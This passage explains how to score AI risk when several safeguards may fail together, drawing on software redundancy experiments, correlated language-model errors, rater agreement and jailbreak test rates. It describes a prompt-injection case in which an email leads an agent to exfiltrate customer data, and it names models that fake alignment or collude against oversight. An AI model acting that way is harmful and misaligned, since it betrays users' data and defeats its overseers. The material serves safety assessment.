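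Their example is OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that a software developer uses to answer customers' emails and run a booking database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email, hoping that the agent will send back other customers' data. The attack has two objectives, which are to make the agent follow the instructions and to get the data out. The data can leave through a command that the agent runs, an email, or an image link that the developer's messaging app opens automatically. The risk score starts at 9. Isolating the agent's commands from the network blocks the first route, but the score stays at 9 because the other two are still easy. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who the agent can email and removes suspicious links from its messages.

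Under stacking, each of these controls would lower the score as soon as the developer installed it. In MATRA, the score drops from 9 to 3 only when the last of the three is installed. This is sensible if the attacker knows all the routes and can switch between them freely, but too pessimistic if the attacker knows only one route, since blocking that one would be enough.

The rule can also err in the other direction. It scores an objective by its easiest route, which can understate the objective's likelihood. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 27 percent, but the rule gives 10 percent. It then scores the attack by its hardest objective, which can overstate the attack's likelihood. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds a quarter of the time, but the rule gives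 half. These two errors don't reliably cancel out. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend also looking at all the feasible routes together.

CORTEX, a scheme that Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, based on more than 1,200 reported AI incidents, adds its terms instead of multiplying them. With its default weights, the score is

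0.35 × U + 0.15 × C + 0.15 × G + 0.10 × T + 0.10 × E + 0.15 × R

CORTEX calculates U from likelihood times impact. The next four terms describe the social context, governance, technical exposure and environment, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. All these terms range from 0 to 1. For general-purpose AI, R is normally between 0.4 and 0.7, and lower if controls such as logging and fallback systems are in place. CORTEX has no rule for combining safeguards because the assessor chooses one value of R for all of them together.

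When R is added, a given improvement in safeguards lowers the score by the same amount, however large the risk is. Moving R from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers any score by 0.045. In the example of a public chatbot, hidden or manipulative instructions score 0.756, and even a perfect safeguard, with an R of 0 instead of 0.60, would leave a score of 0.666. The two types of failure with a likelihood rating of 0 still score 0.438, entirely from the other five terms.

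Adding a safeguard can raise the risk score through the governance term, G. Muhammad and colleagues assign higher values of G to systems that need more oversight, but also to organizations that already have better oversight. A company that moves from documented procedures to externally audited ones can raise its G by 0.1, which adds 0.015 to its risk score. To lower its score overall, it would have to reduce R by more than 0.1 at the same time.

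## When mitigations fail together

Stacking multiplies the fractions of risk that the mitigations leave, which gives the right answer only if the mitigations fail independently. Two layers of protection, A and B, are independent if B is just as likely to fail when A has failed as when A has worked. The chance that both fail is then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Multiplying failure probabilities across more than two layers requires each layer's chance of failing to stay the same whatever all the others have done. Checking the layers in pairs isn't enough to establish this. Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently, and C fails whenever exactly one of them does, and only then. Every pair is independent, but the three never fail together. If C instead fails whenever A and B both fail or both work, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together a quarter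 of the time. Multiplying gives an eighth in both cases.

Another form of the multiplication is correct whether or not the layers are independent:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails when A has failed)

Assessors should measure the second layer's reduction factor on the cases that the first layer missed. If a chatbot's second filter catches 90 percent of all dangerous replies but only 20 percent of those that the first filter missed, its reduction factor should be 0.2. An assessor who tests the filters separately will measure 0.9 instead.

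### Two layers that each fail 10 percent of the time

The table shows how often both layers fail under different assumptions, if each fails on 10 percent of cases.

| Assumption about the two layers | Both fail |
|---|---|
| They never fail on the same case | 0 |
| They are independent | 1 percent |
| One shared cause accounts for 10 percent of each layer's failures | About 1.8 percent |
| Their failures have a correlation of 0.3 | 3.7 percent |
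| Their failures have a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 percent |
| They always fail on the same cases | 10 percent |

The first and last rows are the limits. The two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. The health chatbot drafts about 1,000 dangerous replies a year. Two filters that each miss one in ten would let through about 10 of these if their failures were independent, but could let through as many as 100 if they missed the same replies.

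The third row uses a common-cause model. Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of each layer's failures comes from something that disables both layers, such as a power cut, and that the rest are independent. With a shared fraction of 10 percent, a shared cause disables both layers in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases, and independent failures coincide in 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 percent. The shared cause matters more as the layers improve. If each layer failed 1 percent of the time, the model would give about 0.11 percent, which is 11 times the figure for independent layers. Adding layers doesn't help much, since a cause that disables all of them occurs just as often.

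The correlation rows use a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of AI models. If the layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ between two layers' failures is 0 when the layers fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. If each layer fails with probability 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failure rate, from 1 percent to 1.9 percent.

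### Why separately built layers fail together

Some common causes of failure are easy to find by looking at the equipment. For example, the safety functions in Jahanian's road tunnel shared a control system. Layers that share no equipment and were developed independently can also fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them to handle.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this matters. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system uses the answer that most of the programs give. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined the difficulty of an input as the fraction of their programs that would fail on it. If we pick two of the programs at random and give them an input of difficulty θ, both fail with probability θ². Averaging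 over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Randomly chosen programs therefore fail independently only in that case, even if their programmers worked in complete isolation.

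Suppose 90 percent of inputs defeat a layer 1 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent defeat it 91 percent of the time. The layer fails on 10 percent of inputs overall. Two such layers both fail with probability

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

or about 8.3 percent, although on any given input one layer's failure has no effect on the other's. When the first layer fails, the input is a hard one 91 percent of the time, so the second layer will probably fail too. It stops only 17 percent of what the first one missed. A third layer lowers the joint failure rate to 7.5 percent, and even ten layers leave 3.9 percent.

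*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which one input makes up 99 percent of use and no program fails on it. Four rarer inputs cause all the failures. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 (0.0058 squared) expected if they failed independently.

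These results are averages over all the pairs that programmers might have produced, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failures, because the probability of a joint failure varies with the input. In the example with hard and easy inputs, the correlation between the two layers is 0.81. If the share of hard inputs fell to 1 percent, the correlation would fall to 0.43, even with both layers unchanged. An assessor therefore can't measure a correlation on one set of test cases and assume that it holds for another.

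### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 9 students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

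They then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The published statistics imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

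The average hides large differences between pairs. The table compares four pairs, each with one program from Virginia and one from California. The expected figure is the product of the two failure rates.

| Programs | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Expected joint failures | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 | 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
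| 3 and 22 | 2,297 | 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 | 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other, although 22 was the least reliable of all. An assessor could not have predicted from how the students wrote the programs which pairs would fail together and which would fail almost independently.

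Some of the joint failures came from similar mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot about the 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. Four students shared a different mistake that rarely caused joint failures. They wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but the mistake made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

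The extra programs still helped. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program rate would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

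### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used a casual programming process and too few acceptance tests, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

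Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that testing independence means checking whether programs fail on the same inputs, not counting identical faults, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed for this test. Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average failure rate was 0.27, which makes it hard to blame poor programming for their results.

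The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One of the former students argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors. If they make different errors, the system detects the disagreement and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure too, because the purpose of voting is to keep the system working. Either definition can be reasonable, depending on the use. A chatbot can refuse to answer when its filters disagree, but a flight control system has to keep flying the aircraft.

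The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's result is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the paper on this follow-up, explains that engineers can't assume redundancy will work for software as it does for hardware, because physical parts wear out separately while software fails through design faults. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program written by students, and they said the result might not extend to other programs. The follow-up makes it much less likely that their result was a fluke, but the degree of dependence still has to be measured for each system.

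### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different development method, with its own easy and hard inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other:

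P(both fail) = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs built in deliberately different ways can fail together less often than independent ones. This table shows what happens to the two layers that each fail on 1 percent of their easy inputs and 91 percent of their hard ones if the hard inputs are not the same for both.

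| Overlap between the two layers' hard inputs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| The same 10 percent of inputs are hard for both | 8.3 percent |
| Half of each layer's hard inputs are hard for both | 4.2 percent |
| No input is hard for both | 0.19 percent |

Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time in every row. With no overlap, the joint failure rate is about 0.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for independent layers.

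An assessor can rarely claim this benefit in advance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, because measuring how hard each input is for a method would take many programs built by that method. They also warn that the more unusual method may produce worse programs. If those programs fail often enough, a pair built by the two different methods can be less reliable than a pair built by the better method alone. The result is more useful to designers, who should look for a second layer that works well where the first is known to be weak.

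### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

AI developers often describe their safety measures as defense in depth, meaning layers of protection that cover for one another. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether the layers have different weaknesses. They point out that if ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. A small shared cause is enough to remove most of the benefit. If 10 percent of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten, the probability that all ten fail would be about 0.01, which is 100 million times higher than if they were independent.

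Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, systems that pretend to be aligned during training, and systems that collude with each other.

Three of the techniques share almost all their failure modes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The second technique is a variant in which another AI model does the rating. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three fit easily into companies' existing training methods and rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. If that stops being true for very capable systems, adding the second and third techniques to the first won't help much.

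Debate and representation engineering are the least similar pair among the affordable techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned but fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early in training might fool it. Dung and Mai conclude that the combination would cover almost all the failure modes, if the two techniques are compatible. But both are vulnerable to the most widely shared failure mode, in which a model behaves well in training and generalizes dangerously to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposal for building systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, avoids this failure. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less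 capable than ordinary ones, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's judgment, and they call it exploratory. It also records only whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how often it would fail. Two techniques that share six failure modes could be nearly independent if those conditions are very unlikely, but one likely shared condition would be enough to make them fail together. The analysis is therefore useful for finding dependent layers, but it can't supply a correlation to use in a risk score.

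These conditions also differ from the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A system receives both hard and easy inputs in a day's use. But if a model is deceptive, it is deceptive for every request, and all the techniques that depend on its honesty may fail at the same time and keep failing. If the chance of this is 5 percent, adding more techniques of the same kind won't bring the chance that they all fail below 5 percent.

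### Correlated errors between language models

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, because ten programs cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Developers also use one language model to check another's work, and companies may filter a chatbot's replies with a second model. Whether these arrangements work depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

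*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that replacing two weak filters with two strong ones could lower each one's failure rate while making their failures less independent. However, the paper did not measure how often both models were wrong, which is the figure needed to estimate how often two filters fail together.

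Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent models would have been expected to do this less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

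effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Nine models are worth about 2.2 votes by this formula, and no number of models with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91 percent of the time.

Kohli found that differences in item difficulty accounted for only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because they define difficulty by how often the programs themselves fail, while Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed. Some items are apparently easy for people but hard for language models, so a developer can't find the weaknesses that models share just by asking people which cases look difficult.

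Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but even 3.0 percent is above the prediction. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models fail together, for the same reason as in the example with layers A, B and C.

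Majority voting among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent. Confidence doesn't reliably identify shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer to science questions, and gave it consistently when asked again. The sample was small, and some of the shared errors may come from flawed questions. All such studies have this problem, because a mistake in the answer key makes every good model look wrong at once.

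Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using models from different companies keeps them from making the same errors. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity using two kinds of simple classifier. With the first kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the second kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

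Under the formula for joint failure, two layers that each fail 20 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, both fail 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each layer to a 15 percent failure rate reduces it to 6.8 percent. A company choosing a second filter should therefore not accept a much less accurate one merely because it comes from a different company than the first.

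Most of these studies used questions with known answers, so the correlations could be higher or lower for filters that screen for dangerous replies. The figures also come from fixed sets of questions, but an adversary can search for inputs that defeat every layer.

### Scoring layers that may be dependent

The most direct solution is to test the layers together. A company with two filters can collect dangerous replies, run each through both filters and count how many get past both. If none of 299 replies gets through, the company can be 95 percent confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 percent, provided the replies are a random sample of the dangerous replies the chatbot would produce. The company doesn't have to assume that the filters fail independently or estimate a correlation. If it can't test both filters at once, it can run the replies that the first filter missed through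 the second and use that result as the second filter's reduction factor.

Testing mitigations together can confirm only moderate claims of reliability. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers completed about that many tests for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Confirming the 10⁻¹⁰ failure rate calculated for ten independent techniques would take about 46 billion tests. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At extreme levels of reliability, experiments can't show that programs fail independently, so anyone who multiplies their failure rates is relying on an untested assumption.

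When a company has only separate test results for each filter, it can improve on plain multiplication by sorting the test cases into classes, such as common and unusual ways of asking for a dose. It multiplies the filters' failure rates within each class, then averages the products, weighting each class by how common it is. In the example with easy and hard inputs, this gives the correct 8.3 percent, whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 1 percent. Real classes still mix easier and harder cases, so Littlewood and colleagues treat the result as the lowest failure rate anyone should claim.

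An assessor can also report the residual likelihood as a range. If two layers each miss 10 percent of cases, the residual likelihood is 1 percent if they fail independently and 10 percent at worst, when both miss the same cases. If 10 percent is acceptable, nobody needs to study the dependence. If only 1 percent is acceptable, the decision depends on whether the layers fail independently, which the company can then test.

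Gorbett and colleagues found a way to put a lower bound on the joint error rate without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In an illustration with 100 pairs, both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those. This establishes a joint error rate of at least 6 percent. The check misses the other four shared errors, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a low result doesn't show that the models are independent.

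The simplest rule is to count dependent mitigations only once. BenchRisk multiplies the factors of all the mitigations a benchmark has adopted, whether or not they overlap. Suppose three mitigations against one failure mode have likelihood factors of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first two rely on the same employees keeping the same files secret. Multiplying all three leaves 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 percent of the likelihood. Counting only the stronger of the first two leaves 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent. An assessor who isn't sure that the third is independent can count only the strongest of all and report 30 percent.

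This rule leaves some real protection out of the score, as the 17-fold improvement from voting in Knight and Leveson's experiment shows. But an assessor can restore the credit once a joint test measures how much the second layer adds. In layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers already place the burden of proof on whoever claims the credit.

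## Where the ratings and reduction factors come from

Every severity rating and reduction factor in a residual risk score comes from judgment, testing, or both. BenchRisk relies on the judgment of a committee, which sets the numbers, and of reviewers, who determine which mitigations each benchmark has adopted. A company that runs a chatbot can replace some of the judgment with measurement by sending dangerous replies through its filter and counting how many get past.

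### How often raters agree

McGregor and colleagues tested how often reviewers agree. Five co-authors separately judged whether the makers of BBQ, the social bias test, had adopted each of the 196 mitigations. All five agreed on 117, one dissented on 33, and two dissented on 46.

One way to summarize this is to ask how often two raters picked at random gave the same answer. On a unanimous item they always did. With one dissenter, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, and with two dissenters, 4 of the 10 do:

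observed agreement = (117 × 1 + 33 × 0.6 + 46 × 0.4) ÷ 196 = 0.792

This figure flatters the raters, because people who answered yes or no at random would also agree quite often. Fleiss' kappa, the statistic that McGregor and colleagues report, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the raters gave the same overall mix of yeses and noes but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The BBQ test produced a kappa of 0.53, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.557. The raters' agreement was therefore a little more than halfway between chance and perfect. Kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate".

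These disagreements can move a score a lot, because BenchRisk gives each mitigation either full credit or none.

McGregor and colleagues also simulated having a single rater score BBQ. They drew 100 sets of answers, counting each mitigation as present with the probability that one of the five raters would have said so. A majority vote of the five generally came closer than these simulated answers to the answers of one of BBQ's own authors, except on intelligibility, where the raters and the BBQ author disagreed more strongly. McGregor and colleagues think the criteria for that dimension need more work.

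Most of the disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or from questions that called for a subjective assessment. A second reviewer will catch many of the mistakes, but a vague question is harder to fix because two reviewers can discuss it and agree on a reading that nobody else would share.

The test covered only whether each mitigation was present, not how severe a failure is or how well a mitigation works. Raters have more room to disagree when they pick a number between 0 and 1 than when they answer yes or no. BenchRisk's definition of severity refers to the "relative consequence of mitigating/remediating the failure mode", but its four severity bands describe the damage that the failure itself could do, so two careful raters could give different numbers because they were rating different things.

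Raters can also agree and be wrong. McGregor and colleagues tried once to compare their scores with what later happened. If the longevity scores are accurate, models should take longer to master benchmarks with high scores. The researchers found seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human score for comparison. On the private version of ARC-AGI, which has a high longevity score, models improved comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024. They improved faster on the other six. McGregor and colleagues consider this sample far too small to support a conclusion.

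### Consistency in hospitals and software security

Older fields have the same problem. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two groups of hospital staff in the same British health trust separately analyzed how patients receive two antibiotics. Only about 17 percent of the failures they identified appeared on both lists. The groups also gave markedly different scores, so they would have worked on different failures first.

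The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a software security standard, is meant to prevent this. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, calculated from answers to set questions, such as whether an attack works only if the victim clicks on something. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to the same flaws. The set questions do make it easier to find the source of a disagreement.

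AI developers may soon depend on a similar system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Before comparing two companies' jailbreak scores, it would be worth having staff from both rate the same jailbreaks, as McGregor and colleagues did with BBQ.

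### Biases and how to reduce them

Averaging several raters' scores reduces random disagreement but not a bias they share, such as anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel in front of people and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Since even an irrelevant number shifted people's estimates, a rater who sees a committee's earlier factor of 0.7 will probably stay near 0.7.

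People also tend to compress the scale of likelihoods. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. An assessor with the same tendency would rate rare and frequent failure modes as closer in likelihood than they are. When people give a range, they usually make it too narrow, so the true value falls outside a "90 percent" range much more than 10 percent of the time.

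Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting estimates from experts while limiting these effects. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes one. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and then the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The experts discuss the differences and privately revise their answers, which the facilitator then averages. Asking for the extremes first makes it harder to anchor on a best guess, and writing privately stops the most senior person from setting the answer.

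Suppose five experts estimate what share of dangerous replies the health chatbot's filter lets through, and answer 2, 5, 5, 30 and 40 percent. The average is about 16 percent, which is far from every estimate. When the experts discuss their answers, they find that the three with low estimates were thinking of ordinary patients, while the other two were thinking of people who keep rewording a question until it works. Averaging at the start would have hidden this difference. The facilitator should then ask for a separate estimate for each kind of user.

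Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) adds a way to check the experts. The facilitator includes some questions whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true answer about as often as they say they will and are narrow enough to be informative. An AI company could do this by holding back the results of a finished safeguard test and asking its experts to predict them.

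Elicitation takes time, and BenchRisk has 449 numbers, one for each of its 57 severities and two for each of its 196 mitigations. It makes sense to elicit carefully only those that could change a decision. Elicitation also can't produce knowledge that none of the experts has. If nobody has tested a filter against determined attackers, a good procedure should end with a wide range.

### How errors multiply

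Wide ranges get wider when a scheme multiplies them. Suppose three independent mitigations protect against one failure, and the experts know only that each leaves between 20 and 60 percent of the risk. The share left by all three is then anywhere from

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Each of the three estimates is uncertain by a factor of 3, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With five such mitigations, the factor would be 243. Using the middle of each range gives 0.064, or "6.4 percent of the risk remains", which looks precise but doesn't show this uncertainty.

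The extremes are unlikely if the three errors are unrelated, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If every value between 0.2 and 0.6 is equally likely for each mitigation, the product falls between about 0.02 and 0.13 nine times in ten. But the same people usually rate all three, so the errors can be related even when the mitigations are independent. A panel that is too optimistic about one filter is probably too optimistic about the others, in which case the true figure could well be close to 0.216.

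The ranges also show what to measure. Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if less than 10 percent of the risk remains. A range of 0.008 to 0.216 extends both below and above that limit, so the company can't decide yet. If it tests one mitigation and finds that 20 percent of the risk remains, the range narrows to between 0.008 and 0.072, and the company can release the chatbot without testing the other two. If the test finds that 50 percent remains, the range is 0.02 to 0.18, and the company has to test another mitigation.

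Uncertainty compounds when ranges are multiplied. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, estimated the chance that somebody develops and uses a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the estimate, reports that the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500, so three ranges that each look reasonable produce a 400-fold range. With ten such groups, the total would run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that thezvi reports.

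thezvi thinks the chances of an attempt and of use are both much too low, given the historical record of states. Doubling both would quadruple the result, and no further arithmetic can settle who is right. The spread also affects what number to plan around. If 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 were equally plausible, the average risk would be about 1 in 100, because the high estimate contributes nearly all of it. A "middle" value of 1 in 1,000, which is as many times larger than the low estimate as it is smaller than the high one, would understate the expected loss tenfold.

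### What a test without failures shows

Tests replace opinions about a safeguard with counts, but a count has a range too. If a filter faces 300 dangerous replies and stops them all, its miss rate isn't necessarily zero. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

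(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If the filter misses nothing in 300 trials, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is no higher than about 1 percent. This is because a filter with a true miss rate of 1 percent would get through 300 trials without a miss about one time in 20.

A few misses raise the bound, as these results from 300 trials show:

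| Misses in 300 trials | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 percent |
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 3 | 1.0 percent | 2.6 percent |

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company reaches 300 by sending 30 different dangerous replies through the filter ten times each. If the filter always treats the same reply the same way, the company has run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5 percent. Test sets made of many slight variations on a few ideas have the same weakness, although it is harder to say how many independent trials they amount to.

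The bound also doesn't cover cases unlike those in the test. A filter that stops 300 replies written in English may fail in Welsh. When the failure depends on an opponent, the result also depends on the testers' skill. thezvi reads Anthropic's figures as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other search methods. If a weaker team had found nothing, that would have reflected the team's limits more than the safeguard's strength. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sensibly reports its failure to find a reusable jailbreak for two leading models as a lower limit of about $14,000 on what its method would cost an attacker, not as proof of safety.

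### One attempt or a hundred

A failure rate from a test applies to the unit the testers counted. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4 percent for requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons.

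An attacker doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.014 and n = 100, this is about 76 percent. The table shows the same calculation for three models' chemical weapons results, in percent.

| Model | One attempt (measured) | 10 independent attempts | 100 independent attempts |
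|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 13 | 76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 21 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 44 | 99.7 |

The models rank in the same order per attacker as per attempt, but the differences between them are smaller. Suppose a company improved its safeguards enough to go from Gemini 4 Neon's rate to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The reduction factor would be about 0.75 per attempt, but only 0.24 per attacker who makes 100 attempts. An assessor who uses 0.75 in a score that counts attackers will credit the safeguards with about three times their actual effect.

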